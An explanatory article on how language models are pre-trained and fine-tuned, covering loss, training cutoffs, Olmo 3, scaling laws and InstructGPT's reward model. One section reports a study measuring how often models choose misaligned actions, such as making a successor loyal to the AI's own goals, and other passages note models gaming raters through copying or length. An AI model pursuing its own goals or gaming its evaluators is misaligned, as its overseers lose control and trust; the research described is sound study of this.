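# How large language models are pre-trained and fine-tuned on human feedback, and what a training-data cutoff does to them

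## How a language model is trained, and what a training-data cutoff is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers build the models in two broad stages. In pre-training, the network processes an enormous collection of text, and its numbers are adjusted until it predicts that text well. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant, using example answers and people's judgments of which answers are better. The training-data cutoff is the date at which the text collection stops. The finished model usually contains nothing about later events, and it may answer as if they had never happened unless someone supplies the missing facts.

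### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and predicts tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Most common English words are single tokens, but other languages break into smaller pieces. In the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Different models also split text differently. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a reference sheet for developers from Anthropic, equates a million tokens with roughly 555,000 words under the company's current scheme and about 750,000 under its older one.

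A language model given the words "So long and thanks for" returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's illustration, "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. To write text, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps for each new token.

The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, determine the probabilities. People usually call them weights, though strictly the weights are only most of the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

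Nobody has to label that text by hand, because the right answer to each prediction is the next token in the document. This is usually called self-supervised training (Vassar College lecture slides, 2025). Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a parlour game that the mathematician Claude Shannon used to study English, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and learns the right answer after every miss. In training, each correction also moves the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable, a procedure called gradient descent.

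A language model can learn facts about the world by learning to predict the next word. For example, it can only predict what follows "*A Room of One's Own* was written by" well if something in its weights connects that title with Virginia Woolf. Training on billions of such sentences stores a great many connections, including biases such as following "The professor said that" with "he". It cannot store a connection that appears nowhere in the training text.

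### Loss and perplexity

Training needs a number for how wrong the predictions are. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss. Write p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N for the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came. Then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Take the sentence "The ship left port." and suppose that the model sees "The" and has to predict the rest. With invented probabilities:

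| Token that came | Probability the model gave it | Cost, −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| ship | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| left | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| port | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The losses on the four tokens add up to 4.605, for an average loss of 1.151. The perplexity is e^1.151, or about 3.16, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among a little over three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

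The logarithm makes the loss large when the model gives a very low probability to the token that actually comes next. If "port" is replaced with a place name to which the model gave a probability of 0.001, and the other three probabilities stay the same, the loss on that token is 6.908. The average loss rises to 2.705 and the perplexity to about 15. Text about events after a cutoff can contain many such names.

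*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports a perplexity of 20.5 for OpenAI's model GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank, a test collection older than the modern web. The best earlier result without task-specific training was 35.8. The paper leaves out several tests built from Wikipedia because GPT-3 had already trained on those articles, so a low perplexity would have proved little.

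### One prompt, two continuations

A model that has been pre-trained but not yet post-trained is called a base model. It predicts text well but is not yet a good assistant, because it continues a prompt instead of following the instructions in it. A common example is the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences." According to Jurafsky and Martin, an early GPT model continued it with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old."

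This reply is useless as an answer, but it is quite a sensible prediction, since a line like the prompt could well come from a list of similar exercises. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made much the same point in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 was guessing how the text would continue if it appeared on a random web page. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with post-training, began its reply to the same request with "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

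A user can get answers from a base model by writing a prompt that an answer is likely to follow. If the prompt is "Q:", a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and then "A:", the most probable next token is "Charles", because the web is full of question-and-answer lists. This suggests that much of the ability to answer questions is there before post-training starts. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) takes this view, describing post-training as a way to "unlock" what GPT-3 could already do and reporting that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training.

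### From raw text to a released chatbot

The usual order of work is this:

1. Crawlers copy public web pages, and the developer adds books, reference works and other data, so that there is enough text to train on.
2. Filtering programs throw out duplicates, page furniture and junk, so that the expensive computation goes into better text.
3. Pre-training on next-token prediction gives the model its command of language and most of its knowledge.
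4. Mid-training, a shorter run on selected, higher-quality text, strengthens particular abilities such as handling long documents.
5. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is more next-token prediction but on example prompts with good answers, gets the model to respond to an instruction instead of continuing it.
6. Preference training moves the model towards answers that people judge better, either with the help of a reward model that predicts those judgments (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF) or directly from pairs of answers (direct preference optimisation, DPO).
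7. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves reasoning on problems where a program can check the answer, mathematics above all.
8. Testing before release tells the developer what the model can do, how it misbehaves and which safeguards it needs.

Writers divide this sequence differently. Jurafsky and Martin count four training stages, with no separate mid-training. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, counts three and puts steps 5 to 7 in the last. Anthropic (2026), in its public summaries of the Claude 5.5 models, mentions only pre-training, to give the model language capabilities, and post-training, to make it an assistant with the intended values.

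Training on human preferences predates the first GPT. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the choices and trained the software to score well on it. With about an hour of human time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a good formula. In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced GPT in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pre-trained it on about 7,000 unpublished books by maximising the summed log-probability of each next token, which is equivalent to minimising the loss above, and then fine-tuned it separately for each task. It beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 tasks. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues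 (2019) combined pre-training with learning from human preferences in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. After 60,000 human comparisons, their summarising models copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that this pleased raters who were relying on simple rules of thumb. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues showed that a few examples in its prompt could often replace task-specific fine-tuning. In 2022, InstructGPT was made by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human demonstrations and comparisons.

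### Why there is a cutoff

The training-data cutoff is the date at which a model's training text ends. Developers usually publish one, but *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), from Ai2, the institute that makes the Olmo models, reports research in which the claimed date often did not match the model's knowledge.

The gap between cutoff and release exists because each of the steps listed above takes time. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues downloaded 41 monthly snapshots of the web that the nonprofit Common Crawl made from 2016 to 2019, and filtered them from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. Their paper appeared in May 2020. According to Shankar, the pre-training run now takes several months. Post-training comes next, followed by testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, contains pre-release evaluations in seven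 areas, some of them by outside testers.

The gap between a model's training-data cutoff and its release has recently been fairly short. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a January 2026 cutoff and a release on 9 June, about five months later. Fable 5.1 has a June 2026 cutoff and came out on 1 September. The gap at release is the minimum, because people keep using a model for months or years afterwards. A newer version does not always have a later cutoff. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same June 2026 cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2 as for Fable 5.1.

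Developers freeze a released model's weights, so newer knowledge usually comes with a new model. They don't keep training the released model on the news, partly because training is expensive. When Brown and colleagues discovered that a bug had let some test questions into GPT-3's training text, they left the model as it was because retraining would have cost too much. Continued training would cost less than starting over, but it would undermine the testing. Anthropic ran most of its published evaluations on the final snapshots of the model, and if the weights changed every week, those results would soon describe a version nobody was using.

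A model's knowledge also becomes sparser as events get closer to the cutoff. By that date, an event from three years earlier has appeared in news reports, encyclopedia articles and passing mentions, while people have had almost no time to write about an event from the last few weeks. Shankar found that accuracy in quizzes on dated events fell gradually, partly because training text under-represents recent events and partly because of lucky guesses about the near future. Anthropic accordingly lists two dates for each model, the end of the training data and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" up to which knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Fable 5.1 both are June 2026.

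### Weights and prompt

A fact in a model's answer can come from the weights, which are set during training, or from the prompt, which is the text the model is given to respond to. Reading a prompt does not change the weights, so, as Jurafsky and Martin note, whatever a model picks up in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends.

Researchers call it closed-book when a model answers from its weights alone, and open-book when it can also look up passages. On Natural Questions, a test of fairly fine-grained facts from Wikipedia, Brown and colleagues got 29.9% from GPT-3 with a few examples in the prompt and nothing to look up. An open-book system that fetched passages from an index of 21 million documents scored 44.5%. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 was ahead, 71.2% to 68.0%. This is not quite a clean comparison, since the open-book system had also been fine-tuned for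 the task, but it shows how much a model can store in its weights. For events after the cutoff, however, the weights are useful only for guessing, so the facts have to be supplied in the prompt.

Retrieval software adds information to a model's prompt by searching the web or a database and pasting in what it finds. Developers can also supply information through the system prompt, a block of instructions and facts that they place before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives the current date as an example of what the company supplies to its chat apps in this way.

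The system prompt of Claude Opus 5, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, shows how a developer can give a model information about events after its training cutoff. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Claude Opus 5 has a May 2026 cutoff, so its training text could not cover these events. Anthropic therefore described them briefly in the system prompt, noted there that Claude knows of them "only from this notice", and told the model to confirm the suspension if asked and not to deny it. The chat apps' system prompt does not apply when outside developers use the same model through Anthropic's programming interface. Unless those developers add the facts themselves or let the model search, it will answer questions about the suspension using only what it learned from text that ended in May.

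## Pre-training: how the Olmo 3 base model was made

Most developers disclose little about their training text beyond its cutoff. For its Olmo 3 models, Ai2 published nearly everything: the text, the code, the training logs and copies of the weights saved during training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the work, so readers can follow a model from the raw web to a finished base model. The models come in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The training text ends in December 2024 and the larger model came out in November 2025, so it was about eleven months out of date at release.

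### Turning web pages into training text

Developers collect web pages as HTML, which mixes the article with menus, cookie notices and scripts. Extraction software has to isolate the article, or the model will spend part of its training learning to predict the rest. PDFs are harder, because the file often records where each letter sits on the page but not the reading order. A program that reads straight across a two-column paper produces nonsense. Ai2's own tool, olmOCR, turns each page into plain text in reading order. Ai2 used it to supply Olmo 3 with a large stock of academic papers that earlier open collections lacked.

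Crawled text also contains many duplicates. Hundreds of sites may carry the same news agency report, and a crawler that comes back every month collects the same pages again. Training on all the copies wastes computation and makes the model more likely to memorise them. A program can easily remove exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each document and keeping one document per fingerprint. This method misses copies that differ by even a single date, so developers also look for near-copies by measuring how many short word sequences two documents share. Suppose two versions of an agency report each contain 400 different five-word sequences, and 360 appear in both. Together they contain 440 different sequences, so the overlap is 360/440, or about 0.82. With a threshold of 0.8, developers would remove one version.

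Billions of documents form too many pairs to compare this way, so a technique called MinHash estimates the overlap. It uses a scrambling function to turn every five-word sequence into a number, and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their overlap, 0.82 in the example. Repeating this with many functions gives each document a list of numbers. Comparing the lists gives a good estimate of the overlap, and the program only has to look closely at documents whose lists partly match. Ai2 wrote new software to remove duplicates across its whole collection of trillions of tokens at once. No method catches every copy, and leftover copies of old pages can make a model's knowledge older than its official cutoff suggests.

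Quality filtering usually begins with crude rules, such as dropping pages made up mostly of symbols or pages that repeat the same line. A classifier, a small model trained on examples of good and bad text, then scores what is left. Developers can discard everything below some score. Ai2 went further and repeated the highest-scoring documents several times in the training text, which it calls quality-aware upsampling. This makes the training text depend heavily on the classifier, which learned to judge quality entirely from examples that somebody chose.

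### Choosing the mixture

After cleaning its data, Ai2 had a pool of about 9 trillion tokens, from which it drew a training mix of 5.9 trillion. Web pages make up roughly three quarters of the mix, academic PDFs about 14%, and computer code about 7%. Most of the remainder is mathematical text.

These proportions matter a great deal, but training a 32-billion-parameter model on every candidate mixture would be too expensive. The team instead tested its ideas on small models, with at most 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. Models this small often do no better than chance on tests of mathematics or code, so their scores can't be used to tell which mixture is better.

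Ettinger and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how much probability a small model gives to the correct answer, whether or not it would have chosen that answer. They take the negative logarithm of the probability, as in the cross-entropy loss, and divide it by the length of the answer in bytes. (A plain English letter is one byte.) If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 1 in 1,024, the result is 10 bits over 5 bytes, or 2 bits per byte. A better mixture might raise the probability to 1 in 32, which lowers the result to 1 bit per byte. The model may still get the question wrong, but the developers can see that the mixture has helped. The team studied 25 small models from the Olmo 2 generation and 70 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, to find out which measurements on small models are informative about large ones.

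The ideal mixture might require more good mathematical text than exists, so Ai2 also had to choose proportions that fit the number of tokens each source could provide.

### The training run

During pre-training, the 32-billion-parameter model reads a batch of about 8 million tokens, and gradient descent adjusts its weights once. This repeats with new batches for well over 600,000 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rises for the first 2,000 updates and then gradually declines, so that the model makes larger corrections early in training than late.

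During pre-training, the model processes at most 8,192 tokens at a time, roughly the length of a long magazine article. Three of every four layers use only the last 4,096 tokens, to save computation.

| Stage of the 32B model | Tokens | Nvidia H100 GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion | 512, then 1,024 | 9.5 days, then 35 days |
| Mid-training | two runs of 100 billion | 512 for each run | about 1.5 days |
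| Long-context extension | 100 billion | 1,024 | about 1 day |

Base training took about 47 days in total. At its normal speed of 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU, the cluster could have processed about 6.9 trillion tokens in the time it took to process 5.5 trillion. About a fifth of its capacity was therefore lost to crashes and other engineering problems, even though the run went well. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that base training and nine days of post-training cost $2.75 million together, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes the research that produced the recipe.

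For mid-training, Ai2 combined its best pre-training documents with large amounts of material on mathematics, code and general-knowledge questions. It also added examples of instruction-following and step-by-step reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Even the base model has therefore already been trained on quite a lot of assistant-like behaviour. This matters when comparing it with the finished assistant to find out what fine-tuning adds. The team ran mid-training twice in parallel and merged the two sets of weights into one model.

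The last stage teaches the model to handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. This requires long documents, which are rare among ordinary web pages, so the PDFs were useful again. The collection has 22.3 million documents of more than 8,000 tokens, including 4.5 million of more than 32,000.

### What came out

The table gives average scores for the 32-billion-parameter base model and three others. Marin, from Stanford, is also fully open. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 are open-weight models whose training text remains private.

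| Group of tests | Olmo 3 32B | Marin 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 49.3 | 64.7 | 62.0 |
| Code | 39.7 | 30.8 | 48.3 | 36.3 |
| Multiple choice, science | 74.5 | 75.9 | 82.2 | 80.1 |
| Multiple choice, other | 85.6 | 84.5 | 89.3 | 86.1 |
| Other question answering | 79.8 | 80.3 | 68.5 | 81.6 |

Olmo 3 is well ahead of Marin in mathematics and code, and slightly behind it in two of the other groups. Marin's lead is larger on factual recall, where it scores 55.1 on Natural Questions against 49.0 for Olmo 3. Ai2 prioritized mathematics and code, which left less room in the training mixture for everything else. This may explain Olmo 3's lower scores, though the two models differ in other ways too.

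The mathematics score should be treated with some caution, because the developers used these groups of tests to guide their decisions and could have unintentionally tuned the model to them. They therefore kept a few tests back until after release. On the held-back mathematics test, Olmo 3 scored 29.6 and Llama 40.3, although the two are level in the table. Olmo 3's advantage over Llama in code held up on a fresh test (21.8 to 11.8).

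### Scaling laws: how large a model, and how much text?

Ai2 trained its 32-billion-parameter model on about 172 tokens of text per parameter and its 7-billion-parameter model on nearly 850, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. The move toward more text per parameter began with a Google DeepMind analysis, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). Researchers usually call it the Chinchilla paper, after the model it introduced.

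The team trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that a simple formula described the final loss:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because language is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite amount of text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text. DeepMind estimated that the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter. It tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as its earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.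 Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every evaluation.

The constants in the original paper turned out to be slightly off, and did not agree with its own rule of 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted them in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the formula gives the following for a model of Olmo 3's size and two alternatives:

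| Parameters and tokens | Tokens per parameter | Penalty for model size | Penalty for text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion, 640 billion | 20 | 0.107 | 0.100 | 2.024 |
| 32 billion, 5.5 trillion | 172 | 0.107 | 0.046 | 1.970 |
| 94 billion, 1.88 trillion | 20 | 0.074 | 0.068 | 1.958 |

The models in the last two rows take the same amount of compute to train. By the Chinchilla rule, the 94-billion-parameter model is the better choice, but its predicted loss is only 0.012 lower. It is nearly three times as large, and the compute needed to produce each token grows roughly in proportion to size. The Chinchilla rule doesn't account for the compute needed to run a model after training. A developer that expects heavy use will accept slightly lower quality to cut the compute for every future answer by almost two thirds. The case for this trade-off is even stronger for small models,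 since many people want one that runs on their own computer.

The losses in the table are not forecasts for Olmo 3, because the formula's constants depend on DeepMind's text and how it was split into tokens. The formula also treats every token as equally good, so it leaves out any benefit from Ai2's filtering.

If a developer divides its compute well between parameters and text, a tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss still above E. The next tenfold increase removes about a third of what remains, which is a smaller amount. So if compute grows at a steady rate and nothing else changes, the loss should fall more and more slowly.

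### OpenAI's loss has been falling faster

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that look different. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) released the company's internal record of how well its base models predict text, hoping that AI developers would agree on shared safety limits based on such numbers. The figures are for log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss, on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company held back from training.

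Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.91 and an unnamed later model at about 0.76. From GPT-3.5 to the later model, perplexity fell from about 2.7 equally likely tokens to 2.1. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model at about 0.76 began to produce OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

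METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then fitted a line with one bend to the data for the 13 models in the series. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The sevenfold estimate is not very robust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, and that steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. The slow early rate is therefore mostly an average of one early drop, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and a long flat stretch. The fast rate is based on less than a year of models. Still, a flat stretch followed by a steep fall needs as much explanation as a sevenfold acceleration.

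The most mundane explanation for the bend in METR's line is a backlog of research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and computing capacity kept growing. Once OpenAI solved its problems, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and then use the spare capacity for larger runs. The timing fits, since a model code-named Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw does not claim to have proved this explanation, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default.

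Another possibility is that AI now speeds up AI research. The best evidence comes from a different company, Anthropic, which METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their findings. Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and faster growth in compute did not explain this. The researchers tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Their estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. Even the top of that range is far below seven, and benchmark scores are not the same as loss, so AI assistance could explain part of what happened at OpenAI but is unlikely to explain all of it.

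Compute might also have grown unusually fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. If the points lay on a smooth curve, OpenAI's improvement would have come from more compute, whereas a bend would suggest better methods.

The shape could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. Without a correction, this would make the newer models look worse than they are and exaggerate the flat stretch, though it could not alone produce the steep fall two years later. The set of held-out text is also small. Another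 objection is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked this on 19 open-weight reasoning models and found much the same pattern on web text and code. This weakens the objection but doesn't settle it for OpenAI's own models.

The backlog seems the most likely main cause, because it explains the flat stretch as well as the fall. If so, the loss should soon fall more slowly again as the backlog runs out, whereas if AI is doing the research, the steep decline could continue or get steeper.

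Pre-training loss is only a partial guide to what a finished model can do. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov found that open-weight models with the same base-model loss still gained about 6.9 points a year on a general capability index, about half the rate of the best open-weight models overall.

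METR has suggested why the loss bent sharply while two capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes the suggestion as a hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens.

Comparisons between companies are harder still. Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more pieces than OpenAI's, and Davidmanheim points out that this lowers the loss per token without making the model better. Measuring loss per byte, as Ai2 does in its small-scale tests, would remove this particular problem.

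### Does text about AI change how the model behaves?

A low loss means a model predicts its text well, whatever the text contains. The web includes many novels about murderous computers and a large technical literature on how AI systems might deceive their makers. When a developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, the model might draw on these texts to infer how an AI assistant behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch on different portrayals of AI.

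The researchers made four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each on 500 billion tokens in pre-training and 50 billion in mid-training, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours per run. One version got ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove documents that discussed AI or portrayed other non-human intelligences negatively, about 9% of the pre-training text, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The remaining two got the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems facing high-stakes situations behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). The researchers used other language models to generate nearly 15 million of these documents, in forms such as news stories, research papers and science fiction.

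The researchers measured behaviour with 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers the model two actions. In one example, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers call the second choice misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intend. They wrote synthetic documents to match the 2,671 questions drawn from articles. They wrote none for the 1,503 drawn from textbooks, so that they could test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

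| Base model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and it also worked on the textbook questions. The harm from bad examples was much smaller than the benefit from good ones and did not carry over to those questions, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains so much about rogue AIs that another 1% makes little difference.

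All four models then went through the same post-training, which mostly followed Ai2's recipe for Olmo 3, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and direct preference optimisation on 270,000 pairs of answers. The differences between the models shrank but did not disappear, which suggests that post-training did not simply overwrite what they had learned in pre-training. With a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples.

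Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on text about AI behaving badly was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that represents bad behaviour more clearly may be easier to train out of it. This is plausible, but it complicates the simple view that models come to behave like the text they are trained on.

Adding the good examples only in mid-training, the last 10% of base training, gave most of the benefit, so developers don't need to restart training from scratch. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

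The experiment has several weaknesses. Picking the better of two written options is very different from behaving well as an agent with real tools, and a model can learn which option an AI in a story would choose without being disposed to act that way itself. The thousands of documents behind each article question come close to teaching the test, so the textbook results are more informative. The error bars reflect eight wordings of the prompt, so they do not show how much the results would vary across repeated training runs. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned users asking for dangerous or toxic material, while the questions concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI, and fine-tuning aimed at those behaviours might close much more of the gap. The model's 6.9 billion parameters also make it very small by the standards of 2026, so it is unclear whether a 1% share of encouraging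 stories would do as much for a leading model.

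## Fine-tuning on human feedback: InstructGPT

A base model continues text, so developers have to train it further before it will reliably do what a user asks. The standard method for doing this with human judgments comes from InstructGPT, a family of models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters that OpenAI made from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for outside developers in January 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Developers have since changed or replaced many parts of the method, but the basic approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has lasted. The philosopher Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, still calls it the dominant way of training models on people's preferences.

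### What it built on

The idea of learning a reward from human choices came from Christiano and colleagues' work on Atari games and simulated robots. They asked people to choose between clips instead of scoring each one because people found it much easier to be consistent that way. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from 900 such choices. The team also found that people have to keep judging clips as the software changes. When the team collected all the choices at the start of training, the software sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys.

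Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collecting about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those by the people who wrote the posts 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%.

In earlier summarising experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, the labellers (people hired to judge answers) often disagreed with the researchers about what a good summary was. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking their work. These labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

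Part of the larger feedback-trained model's improvement came from writing longer summaries than the original authors. Correcting for length lowered its preference score by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. The reward model also gave length more weight than people did. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

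For InstructGPT, OpenAI kept this method almost unchanged and applied it to nearly everything its customers asked for. It used a separate set of prompts for each of three steps:

| Step | Training prompts | Written by labellers | Sent by customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
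| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

### Demonstrations

OpenAI needed prompts like the ones people would send to an assistant, but GPT-3's customers rarely wrote plain instructions because GPT-3 was bad at following them. The labellers therefore wrote the first prompts themselves, making up some freely and basing others on uses that people had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained an early model using these prompts, let customers try it on a web page called the Playground, and collected the prompts they typed there. About 46% of those asked for a piece of writing, 12% were general questions and 11% asked for ideas. At least 96% of the data was in English.

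Labellers then wrote an example answer, or demonstration, for each prompt in the first set, and OpenAI used these for supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the demonstrations for 16 passes. Its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first pass, which is normally a sign to stop training, but people's ratings of its answers kept improving with further passes. This is probably because most requests have many good answers, and the loss can rise when the model becomes very confident in one that differs from the labeller's. Loss on human-written answers is therefore a poor guide to how much people will like the model's own answers.

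### Ranked answers and the reward model

Demonstrations are slow to write, and they contain no examples of what to avoid. In the second step, labellers read several answers to the same prompt, rated each from 1 to 7, noted faults such as invented facts, and ranked the answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the labellers produced far more comparisons than if they had read two answers at a time.

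The reward model is a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. OpenAI trained it with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

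If A's reward is higher by 1, this gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other in the same way, and a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

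| Reward gap in favour of A | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the labeller chose A | Loss if the labeller chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Training raises the rewards of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones, most strongly where the prediction was confidently wrong. The predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward would not change them. To set a zero point, OpenAI shifted all the rewards so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

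As the gap between the two scores grows, the formula's predicted preference approaches 100%, but a tired person will sometimes click the wrong answer even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person had chosen at random. InstructGPT's loss doesn't include this correction, so a mistaken click on an easy pair counts as strong evidence of a preference.

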